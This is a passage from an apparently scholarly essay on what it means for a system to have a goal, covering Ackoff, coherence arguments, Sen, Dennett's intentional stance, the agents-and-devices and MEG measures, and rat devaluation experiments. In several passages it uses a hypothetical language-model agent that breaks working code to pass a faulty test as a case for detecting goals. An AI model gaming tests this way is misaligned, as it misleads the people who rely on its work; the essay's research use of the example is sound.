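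*Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (Ackoff, 1971) had set out the central definitions a year earlier. If exactly one of a set of outcomes will happen, and the system could obtain any of them with certainty, the relative value of each outcome is the probability that the system will produce it. For example, if a rat is sure to get whichever of two drinks it chooses, and it chooses sugar water on 70 trials out of 100, sugar water has a relative value of about 0.7. The preferred outcome is the one with the highest relative value, and a purposeful system's goal is a preferred outcome that it can obtain within a specified time.

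The words "with certainty" matter because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A rat that presses the lever for plain water may prefer plain water, or it may not have learned which lever gives sugar. In his mathematical treatment of choice, Ackoff therefore kept the value of an outcome separate from the probability that an action would produce it. A chooser in what he called a purposeful state must have some probability of taking each of at least two actions, it must value some outcome, and the actions must differ in how likely they are to produce that outcome. Taken literally, this excludes a chooser that never takes the worse action.

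Ackoff then classified systems by what they can choose.

| Type of system | Ackoff's example | Means | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-maintaining | Heating with a thermostat | One fixed reaction to each event | Fixed |
| Goal-seeking | An electronic maze-solving rat | Chosen | Fixed |
| Purposive | A computer that plays tic-tac-toe and checkers | Chosen | Varies, but something else determines it |
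| Purposeful | A human being | Chosen | Chosen |

When the electronic rat hits a wall, it turns right. If something stops it again it goes the opposite way, and if that fails it goes back the way it came. Ackoff counts this as choice because the same event, a bump, leads to different responses in an unchanging environment until the rat succeeds. He uses "purposive" more narrowly than most older texts do, for a system that pursues several goals with something in common, such as winning, but does not select among them. A computer that plays several games, for example, plays whichever one its instructions call for. A purposeful system can change its goals while conditions stay the same, and Ackoff says it thus "displays will".

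Neither boundary is as clear as the table suggests. The electronic rat's next turn depends on the bump and on how many times something has just stopped it. If an observer includes that number in the conditions, the turn is as fixed as the thermostat's reaction. At the other boundary, a computer that picks between tic-tac-toe and checkers with a random number generator changes its ends under constant conditions, but few people would say that the generator gives it a will. A system must therefore do more than vary its ends, and its choices between them must follow some pattern. A ranking of the ends would supply a pattern, but only if ascribing a ranking to a system ruled out some possible behaviour.

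### The triviality objection

Some writers on AI safety used coherence arguments, which rely on theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, to argue that advanced AI systems would be goal-directed. Suppose an agent will pay a coin to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and another to swap the plum for an apple. It ends up with its original apple and three fewer coins. Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that, more generally, an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, and so would look like an expected utility maximiser.

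Shah objected that this tells us almost nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can construct such a function by assigning utilities to whole histories, meaning complete sequences of what the system observes and does. For example, a lamp that can be on or off in each of three minutes has eight possible histories. If it is on for the first minute and off for the next two, we can assign a utility of 1 to "on, off, off" and 0 to the other seven histories, and the lamp's behaviour maximises that function. We could do the same for any of the other seven.

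It also works for any policy that prescribes a definite action in each situation. Let

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in the history *h* is the one the policy prescribes, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

The policy is certain to score 1, and any policy that might depart from it along the way has a lower expected score. If the policy involves chance, we can give a utility of 1 to every history it might produce, and it will still be optimal, though other policies may tie with it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise points out that any record of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

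This makes every apparently inconsistent pattern of choice consistent. The agent with the apple may most want a history in which it swaps fruit in a circle. The shopper may rank "pears on Monday, apples on Tuesday" above all else.

Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces the argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not imply goal-directedness. Fernandez accepts that the argument is sound, but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

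Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that the coherence arguments imply a pressure on systems to behave this way. An agent that keeps losing by its own standards does have a reason to change. But her argument is about which systems we should expect to find in future, not how to recognise a goal in an existing system, and Shah is right to object to using mere fit for that purpose.

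### Which utility functions count?

The obvious repair is to let utility depend only on outcomes, not on the route to them. Assuming the agent that traded in a circle prefers more coins to fewer, its choices then fit no utility function over fruit and coins, because it could have kept both the apple and the three coins.

How much a utility function rules out depends on what its utilities can attach to. Suppose a rat enters two boxes in turn, and in each the left lever gives food and the right lever gives a shock. There are four possible policies: left in both boxes, right in both, and the two mixtures. If utilities attach only to food and shock, pressing left in both boxes fits a rat that prefers food, and pressing right in both fits one that prefers shocks. The mixtures fit only a rat that is indifferent. But if a separate utility can attach to each press in each box, utilities can explain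 all four policies equally well.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, built a measure on a similar idea. Every policy may be optimal for some reward function, but some policies are optimal for far more reward functions than others. Their measure compares two ways of drawing a policy at random. The first draws it directly from all possible policies, and the second draws a reward function and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's score is the probability of getting it by the second method divided by the probability of getting it by the first.

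In the two boxes, drawing a policy directly at random gives each of the four policies a probability of 1/4. If we instead draw random values for food and shock and solve for the best policy, we get left-left half the time and right-right the other half. The two consistent policies therefore score 2 and the mixtures score 0. If we draw a separate value for every press, all four policies score 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

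Xu and Rivera also sampled sparse reward functions, which reward only some states or moves, expecting them to favour planning several steps ahead. In one experiment they generated 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions, found optimal policies for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. They trained a program to tell the optimal policies from the random ones. The best clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less. This clue makes sense when rewards are distant, but it would count against a night watchman whose goal is to stay at his post.

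They tried something similar on a language model, Llama 2. One version received a training signal from every word-fragment in a text, and another from only one random fragment. A program that read the models' internal activity could distinguish the two versions, even when they had trained on a different set of texts. This preliminary result shows that the spread of the training signal has a detectable effect on a model's internal activity, but not that the model with the sparser signal was pursuing anything.

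Restricting utility to outcomes also excludes some real goals. Someone who wants to run a marathon wants to reach the finishing line by running, so taking a taxi there would not satisfy her. We could add "having run there" to the outcome, but that would bring back part of the history that the restriction was meant to exclude. The restriction also fails to exclude the marble, which moves just as we would expect of something that ranked the bottom of the bowl highest.

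One could instead accept only simple utility functions. The function in Shah's construction must contain the whole policy, so it is no shorter than a plain description of the behaviour and predicts nothing more. This is a good reason to reject it, but simplicity is a standard that observers use to compare their models, and they cannot derive it from the choices themselves.

Requiring coherence across many situations seems more promising to me than either of these, at least when combined with a fixed list of outcomes. Shah constructs the utility function after the behaviour has been observed. An experimenter could instead list the outcomes in advance, infer from some of the rat's choices that plain water has a utility of 0.6, and then offer the rat a new gamble. The rat could choose differently from what the utilities predict, so the claim about its preferences rules out some possible behaviour.

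The list of outcomes has to come first, though. If the rat's choices reverse on the fourth day, someone defending the claim that it has a consistent preference can always say that plain water on the fourth day is a different outcome from plain water on the third. No two choices are exactly alike, so someone must decide which differences to ignore. Engineers who use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's reward from its behaviour, have to make the same decision before they start.

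### The last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen showed that this decision is hard even for an ordinary choice. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes a dinner guest who politely takes nothing from the fruit basket because only one apple is left. Had there been two, she would have taken one. Her choice between a particular apple and nothing thus depends on whether there is another apple, although she would not have eaten that other apple.

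This breaks a standard consistency condition, that removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice. But the guest is not confused. She would like an apple but does not want to take the last one. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether a chooser is inconsistent from her choices alone, and that we also need to know something about her aims or the norms she follows.

A menu can also carry information. Sen imagines that an acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. If they had offered you tea or cocaine, you might well have gone home.

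Sen had argued earlier, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that choice can also hide a person's motives. In a story he retells, two boys find a large apple and a small one. One tells the other to choose, and his friend takes the large one. The first boy complains that this was unfair but, when asked, says he would have taken the small one himself. "Then what are you complaining about?" says his friend. "That's the one you've got." If choice and preference were the same thing, the friend would be right. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners, while preferring the large one.

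Defenders of revealed preference can reply that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking an apple while another remains. The guest's choices are then consistent, but the same kind of redescription made utility trivial. The philosopher John Broome suggested that we treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule lets us treat taking the last apple as a separate outcome, but presumably wouldn't let us separate outcomes that differ only in date. It also requires the observer to have a standard for what it is rational to care about before inferring preferences from behaviour. We have a rough standard for dinner guests, but it is much less clear what the standard should be for a rat or an AI system.

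Some economists answer that motives don't concern them, since they only want to predict what people will buy. Their position is reasonable for that purpose but less helpful for identifying goals. The boy with good manners may well take the large apple when nobody is looking, so his motive matters to what he will do next.

That case also suggests a partial reply to Sen. An observer can sometimes learn from further choices about a motive that the first choice did not show, for example by leaving the boy alone with the two apples. But the observer would think of this experiment only after guessing that manners might be involved.

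### Applying the choice view to the four cases

The marble's movements fit a ranking, so a theorist who wants to deny that it has a goal has to insist that a goal requires choice. Ackoff's scheme would exclude the marble on this ground. He classes even a compass as a state-maintaining system, because it points north in many different surroundings, and the marble seems to belong in the same class.

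Ackoff himself puts the thermostat in that category too. Its switching fits a ranking of temperatures, but a very limited one. It never lets the temperature fall a degree to save fuel, so its switching doesn't measure the value of warmth relative to anything else. On a strict version of the choice view, it maintains a state but does not have a goal.

The rat is a much better case, because an experimenter can offer it different drinks, vary the odds, and see whether its earlier choices predict the later ones. If it stops pressing a lever once it no longer values the food, its pressing fits a ranking of outcomes. A rat that keeps pressing out of habit fits such a ranking only if we add lever-pressing to the list of things it values. Fixing the list in advance is meant to prevent such additions.

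The language-model agent chooses its means, but its user sets the task, so it resembles Ackoff's game-playing computer more than his human being. Researchers who take the choice view can still investigate whether it is trying to repair the program or merely to get the tests to pass. They can give it many tasks in which these goals require different actions, for example by including a faulty test that a correct program would fail. An agent that breaks working code to pass that test ranks passing above working, at least in that setting. Researchers have also elicited preferences from language models by asking them to choose between described outcomes. With either method, if rewording the instructions changes the agent's choices, researchers have to decide whether its preferences are inconsistent or whether, like the dinner guest, it is responding to a difference that matters.

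## A goal as part of the observer's best model: the intentional stance and its measures

The choice view needs an observer to decide which differences between options matter. Daniel Dennett included the observer from the start by proposing that a system has a goal if treating it as a rational agent with that goal predicts its behaviour well. This test depends on what counts as predicting well, which computer scientists have since tried to quantify.

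### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He describes three ways to do this, which he calls stances.

- From the physical stance, you find out what state the machine's parts are in and apply the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will not respond because nobody has plugged it in.
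- From the design stance, you ignore what the machine is made of and assume that it will work as its designers intended. If you have the program, you can follow its instructions and arrive at the move.
- From the intentional stance, you assume that the computer has certain goals, such as checkmate, and certain information, such as the position on the board. You then work out the best move for a player with those goals and that information, and predict that the computer will make it.

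Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The intentional stance takes much less work, but it is riskier. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks, while a prediction from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly. The intentional stance often can't single out one move. But Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, so a player who can narrow the choice to those few has learned a lot.

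We predict animals' behaviour in the same way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese, even if we know nothing about its brain or its training. The general rule in *True Believers* is to attribute the beliefs a system ought to have, given what it has had a chance to learn, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. For living things, Dennett relies on natural selection to justify this "ought", since selection tends to produce animals that respond sensibly to common dangers and opportunities.

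When such a prediction fails, people usually revise the attributed beliefs before they give up the assumption of rationality. If the mouse walks up to the cat, we suppose that it has not noticed the cat. This is often correct, but an observer who may revise the beliefs after every surprise can keep attributing any goal. The stance is therefore informative only if it predicts behaviour in advance.

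### Does the thermostat want a warm room?

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that people can predict chess computers by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, not that the computers really have any. By 1981 he held the bolder view that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense, because there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way.

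Writers on AI still take both positions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature, so claims about artificial intentionality need independent support. This description fits Dennett's 1971 paper but not his 1981 one.

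The bolder position seems to attribute goals to everything. Dennett considers a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. He replies that the intentional stance does not improve our predictions here. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. A utility function that a theorist constructs after watching the behaviour has the same flaw.

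How much the intentional stance improves an observer's predictions depends on what the observer already knows. An engineer who understands a thermostat's wiring doesn't need the stance, while someone with no mechanical aptitude may find it useful. Dennett did not want the thermostat to have beliefs for one of them but not the other. He answered that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. He developed this claim in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns".

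Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. It can believe that the room is too cold, for instance, and want it to be warmer. He then takes some of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If you connected the same device to a float and a valve, it would regulate the water in a tank without any change inside it. So we can only say that it believes something is too F and wants it to be less F.

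Suppose we improve the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, letting it choose and buy its own fuel, and having it check the windows for draughts. Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to anything other than a heated room and have it still work, so we have more reason to say that its beliefs are about heat and about this room. Dennett thinks that the difference between the simple thermostat and a person is one of degree, though a very large one, and that real beliefs do not suddenly appear at any point between them.

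The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, under which we should speak of goals only when they unite behaviour that no single mechanism unites. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and nothing else. In every case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The ordinary thermostat fails the test, because one mechanism explains every occasion on which it closes its switch. Dennett's improved thermostat might well pass. This seems a better place to draw a line than usefulness alone, since it doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about wiring.

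### A mouse at ten junctions

Dennett gave no way to measure how well the stance works. To see how one might, suppose a mouse comes to ten junctions in turn. At each one, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to put cheese on the left or the right. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on and turns towards it nine times out of ten.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two kinds of description of such a system. An agent description specifies a goal, from which the actions follow. A device description directly specifies which outputs follow which inputs. Each description assigns some probability to what the system did, and Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a probability that the system is an agent.

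In the simplest version, the agent turns towards the cheese with probability 0.9 at each junction, and the device does so with probability 0.5, as it would if it ignored the smell. The probabilities of the mouse's actual sequence of turns are then

agent: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387

device: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

The likelihood ratio, the first divided by the second, is about 39.7. If we initially thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the mouse was an agent, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by 39.7 gives about 4.4 to 1, or a probability of about 0.82.

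This calculation favours the agent in two ways. We chose the figure of 0.9 after seeing what the mouse did. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by averaging over every possible error rate, from 0 to 1. For a choice between two options, an agent that makes the better choice *k* times out of *T* then gives its particular sequence of choices a probability of

1 / [(*T* + 1) × *C*(*T*, *k*)]

where *C*(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to arrange *k* good choices among *T*. For the mouse this is 1/(11 × 10), or 1/110. The likelihood ratio falls from 39.7 to about 9.3, and the probability that the mouse is an agent falls from 0.82 to 0.51.

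The device is also a weak alternative to the agent, because it does not respond to the smell. Another device could link each smell to a turn without having a goal. Suppose the cheese was on each side five times. If we treat this new device as Orseau and colleagues treat theirs, and give it a separate unknown error rate for each smell, it assigns the mouse's turns a probability of 1/180. The turns are now only about 1.6 times as probable if the mouse is an agent as they are if it is this device, and the probability that the mouse is an agent is about 0.15.

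The agent model still does slightly better because it has only one error rate to fit, while the device model has two. More junctions of the same kind would not help much. If the mouse made 90 good turns out of 100, with five mistakes on each side, the ratio would still be only about 6.7. At these junctions, wanting cheese and turning towards a smell lead to the same behaviour. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs a situation where they lead to different behaviour, such as one where the route to the cheese first leads away from it.

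### Agents and devices in a grid

Orseau and colleagues used situations of this kind. They steered a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and calculated whether an agent or a device better explained its path.

Orseau and colleagues define a device as a system that responds only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of square and four possible moves, there are 24 situations, and a device is a table that lists one move for each. There are more than 10¹⁴ such tables. An agent has one of four goals, reaching the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. It knows the grid, works out the quickest route and makes occasional mistakes. Orseau and colleagues averaged over all the tables and all the goals, allowed for errors in both, and gave agents and devices equal prior probability.

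The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each class of description assigned to the path. Lower numbers are better, and a number lower by 1 means that the assigned probability was about 2.7 times as high.

| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
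| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed course for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that a system can count as an agent without being efficient. The balloon was hard to reach, so a device would have been very unlikely to get there. The path with the change of course counts as an agent's only if the calculation allows agents to switch goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the agents' figure is 92.1 and the path counts as a device's.

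Some of these verdicts depend heavily on which hypotheses were listed. One might say that the triangle that turned at every wall wanted to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues reply, reasonably, that a simple turning rule explains its path without any intentions. But their agent hypotheses allowed only balloons as goals, so a triangle that really was avoiding walls would have had little chance of being classified as an agent.

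A related problem is that the method compares only the two classes, so it can favour one even when both fit poorly. It gave a probability of 0.92 that a device had produced the random path, but a hypothesis that gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, which is better than either class.

Orseau and colleagues also considered a device class that contains every possible computer program, with shorter programs given more weight. This seems to avoid the arbitrary choice of tables, but it also nearly removes the distinction between agents and devices. The class now includes planners, such as a program that computes the quickest route to the cheese and then follows it. The penalty for describing an agent as a device is therefore never more than the length of the planning program, however long the agent is observed.

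Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. Devices are then penalised for the time they spend planning, but agents are not. This could make everything look like an agent, so they propose a penalty for agents too. The difference between an agent and a device therefore appears to rest partly on how much calculation an observer can do. They accept this, and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

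In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo propose checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with reading its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. This check involves no comparison with a rival hypothesis, so its result doesn't depend on which rival is chosen. But it requires a model of the system's internal states, which an observer of the mouse doesn't have.

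### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) based a different measure on Dennett's idea. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, an observer first lists the system's choices, the options in each and what the system can observe when it makes them. The observer then picks a utility function to test, such as 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for not getting it.

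The next step is to predict the behaviour of a system with that utility function. MacDermott and colleagues did not want to assume that every goal-directed system is perfect, so they consider every level of success and, for each, take the most random policy that achieves it. The method is named after entropy, a measure of randomness. Suppose that a mouse gets the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The most random policy with that success rate turns correctly 90 per cent of the time whichever side the cheese is on. The mouse could also reach 90 per cent by always turning correctly when the cheese is on the left and 80 per cent of the time when it is on the right, but its wanting cheese and its overall success rate give no reason to expect it to do better on the left.

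Finally, the observer finds which of these policies best predicts what the system does, and subtracts the score of a policy that chooses at random:

MEG = max over *q* of E [ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*) ) ]

Here *q* is one of the most random policies, and *q*(*d* | *s*) is the probability that *q* gives to choice *d* when the system observes *s*. The number of options is *n*. The sum runs over the system's choices, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

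For a single choice, the most random policies give each option a probability in proportion to exp(*β* × *u*), where *u* is the option's expected utility. The number *β* is the rationality parameter. At 0 the policy is completely random, and as *β* grows the policy chooses the better option more and more reliably. For the mouse, we need

*e*^*β* / (*e*^*β* + 1) = 0.9

so *β* is ln 9, or about 2.2. In logarithms to base 2, the average score of this policy is

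0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47

and the score of random guessing is log₂ 0.5 = −1. The difference is about 0.53 bits per choice. A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that did so 80 per cent of the time would score 0.28.

Over ten junctions the mouse scores 5.3 bits, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 39.7 (2 to the power of 5.3), the same ratio as in the simplest version of the agent and device comparison. The two calculations use the same evidence, but MEG involves no prior probability and always uses random choice as the alternative. A mouse that turned towards the smell by reflex, or a machine that looked up every turn in a table, would score the same 0.53 bits per junction. MEG differs here from Dennett's approach, which asks whether the intentional stance predicts better than the other stances rather than better than chance.

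MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling every utility, or adding 5 to each, does not change the MEG score. If the utilities were simply inserted into an earlier method, doubling them would make the mouse look more goal-directed. The researchers also prove that MEG is zero for a system that acts at random and highest for one that always takes the only best option. A task with more choices allows a higher score because it gives more opportunity to gather evidence, so raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

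More oddly, multiplying the utilities by −1 also leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that turned away from the cheese nine times out of ten would also score 0.53 bits with respect to getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such a mouse is not failing by accident. They mention that anyone who prefers a negative score can add a minus sign when a system does worse than chance.

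### When the utility function is unknown

If an observer has no particular utility function in mind, MEG is the highest score for any utility function in some class, such as all the functions that depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. Since scale makes no difference, this class in effect contains only three functions. One assigns higher utility to getting the cheese, one assigns higher utility to not getting it, and one assigns the same utility to both.

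The class of utility functions must not be too broad. If utilities can depend on the system's own actions, every policy that prescribes a definite action gets the highest possible score, which is the triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its text output would therefore not be very insightful. They recommend measuring it with respect to outcomes in the world.

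They also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must score at least as high for the nearer one, provided that the class includes every utility function over each outcome. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal for next week in what the system does about tomorrow.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff that runs along the top row. On 30 per cent of moves, wind also pushes it one square up. The agent gets 10 points for being on the goal, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

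In one experiment the agent chose at random more and more often. When it departed from its best policy with probability 0.1, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At 0.5 these scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 0.9 both were below 0.1. In the other experiment the agent always followed its best policy, and the goal grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
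| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Succeeding at an easy task is weak evidence of trying, so the score for the actual reward mostly fell as the goal grew. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal, as if it wanted only those squares. In the first row, this second score is lower than the score for the actual reward, though in principle the best function should score at least as high. The search may miss the best function, so its result is only a lower limit on the best score.

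Together, the two experiments show what seems to me a weakness in MEG. An agent that followed its best policy for the one-square goal scored 37.8 for the actual reward, yet one that departed from its best policy a tenth of the time scored only 2.4. This is probably because MEG assumes that agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the second agent made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system that has a goal can therefore score low because it errs in an unexpected way.

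### Cheese that is not there

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use variations on the mouse example to object to the definition behind MEG. In one, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They conclude that the definition, as it stands, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

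MacDermott and colleagues had proved the opposite, that a system cannot be goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect. If there is no cheese, every policy has the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is to choose actions at random. The best prediction is then no better than random guessing, and MEG is zero whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this proof in a footnote, but reply that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, since zero is the highest score available in that grid. That is true, but it is not a problem for the measure, because zero is also the lowest score and means that there is no evidence of a goal.

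Their black-hole case is more difficult. A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. Its turns still affect which squares it passes through, so one could argue that it affects what happens, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict depends on how we set up the model. The theorem as MacDermott and colleagues state it covers only cases where no causal path leads from the choices to the utility. But their proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility, which is also true here, so MEG is again zero. It would be positive only if the observer assigned different utilities to different routes into the hole, and that would be a different hypothesis about what the mouse wants.

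In a third case, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so it has only one option, and the highest possible score is log 1, which is zero.

The grid without cheese exposes a real limitation of MEG, though not the one that Rajcic and Søgaard name. A hungry mouse might search every corner of that grid, and we would want to say it was looking for cheese, just as knights looked for the Grail. MEG gives the mouse zero because it calculates expected utility in the actual world, not in the world as the mouse believes it to be. Dennett's stance includes beliefs, and a false belief that there is cheese would explain the search. Orseau and colleagues allow for an agent whose model of its surroundings is imperfect, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) pairs a utility function with a world-model that may be wrong, as when a delivery drone has a mislabelled map. An experimenter who uses MEG can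 get some of the same information by putting cheese in the grid only on some days.

Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest it may help to separate wanting an outcome from being able to bring it about. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities.

A further objection applies when agents interact. If two mice are after the same cheese, the best action for one depends on what the other does, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that calculations that allow for this soon become intractable. An observer who only wants to score one mouse could treat the other's habits as part of the surroundings, but this would fail if the second mouse changed its habits in response to the first, as a competitor would.

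Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure reflects the fit between a system and someone's model of it. Their cases support the narrower conclusion that a score means little until the observer has said which choices and outcomes it covers. MacDermott and colleagues agree with this narrower conclusion and add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of the environment.

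### The marble, the thermostat, the rat and the language-model agent

On Dennett's view, the marble in the bowl has no goal worth mentioning. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, a falling stone. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path directly. Likewise, if we say that the marble wants to be at the bottom, we can predict where it will stop but not how it will swing on the way. The marble's MEG score depends on which options the observer says it has, and MEG does not determine which description is correct. If the observer lists "left" and "right" as options at each moment, a marble sinking through syrup always takes the one that leads to the bottom, and gets the highest possible score. If the observer says that the marble has no options, it scores zero.

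The thermostat is a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues point out that "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so neither description has a clear advantage. They contrast this with the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. It only reacts to the board, as a thermostat does to the temperature, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

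The rat does much better. If it passes Dickinson's test by no longer pressing the lever once it stops valuing the food, and also takes new routes to food it does value, the goal predicts a range of behaviour that would otherwise require a long list of separate rules. Lever pressing alone does not favour the goal, because a simple rule of pressing whenever a lever is in sight would explain it just as well.

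The intentional stance is already common practice for language-model agents. *Trilemma* (2026) reports that in its experiments one could usually attribute a goal to an agent from the first half of its run, and use that goal to forecast the second half far better than without it. The paper makes no claim about the agents' mental states. *Math for AI safety* also calls the stance increasingly useful for predicting AI agents, but treats defining "goal" precisely as a task for mathematicians.

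However, the intentional stance is harder to apply to language models than to animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that we can usually guess what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, and then infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure both what it wants and what it believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also questions whether the usual assumptions for inferring a reward from behaviour hold for these agents.

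For the agent that repairs a program, researchers can at least compare two goals, passing the tests and keeping the code working. Suppose they give it ten tasks with a faulty test, and it breaks working code to pass the test in nine of them. It scores 0.53 bits per task with respect to each goal, because MEG treats consistent failure like consistent success. Researchers would have to add the minus sign that MacDermott and colleagues mention to tell which goal the agent was pursuing. Even then, several other goals might fit the same ten choices.

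## A goal as a cause inside the system: intervention and internal representation

A mouse may make the same turns because it wants cheese or because it turns towards the smell by reflex. Some psychologists and computer scientists therefore hold that a system has a goal only if something inside it, such as an expectation of cheese, helps to produce its behaviour. Watching the mouse is a poor test of this. An experimenter has to intervene, by changing what an action leads to or how much the animal values the outcome, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

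### A rat that no longer likes the food

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend two conditions they first proposed in 1990. An action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action brings about the outcome, which they call a belief, and on the outcome's present value to the animal, which they call a desire. They also want evidence that the two combine rationally to produce the action. A rat that presses a lever out of habit meets neither condition. Because food followed its past presses, the sight of the lever is now enough to trigger another.

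Dickinson's test of value goes back to 1981. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then made one of the foods aversive by letting the rats eat it and injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. For some rats this was the food from the lever, and for the rest it was the free food. All the rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others.

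The lever delivered no food during the test. If it had, the rats could have learned from the taste that pressing now led to something nasty, and even a habit might have weakened. The comparison rats, which had come to dislike the free food, had also been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received food that it already disliked, so to press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned at different times, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

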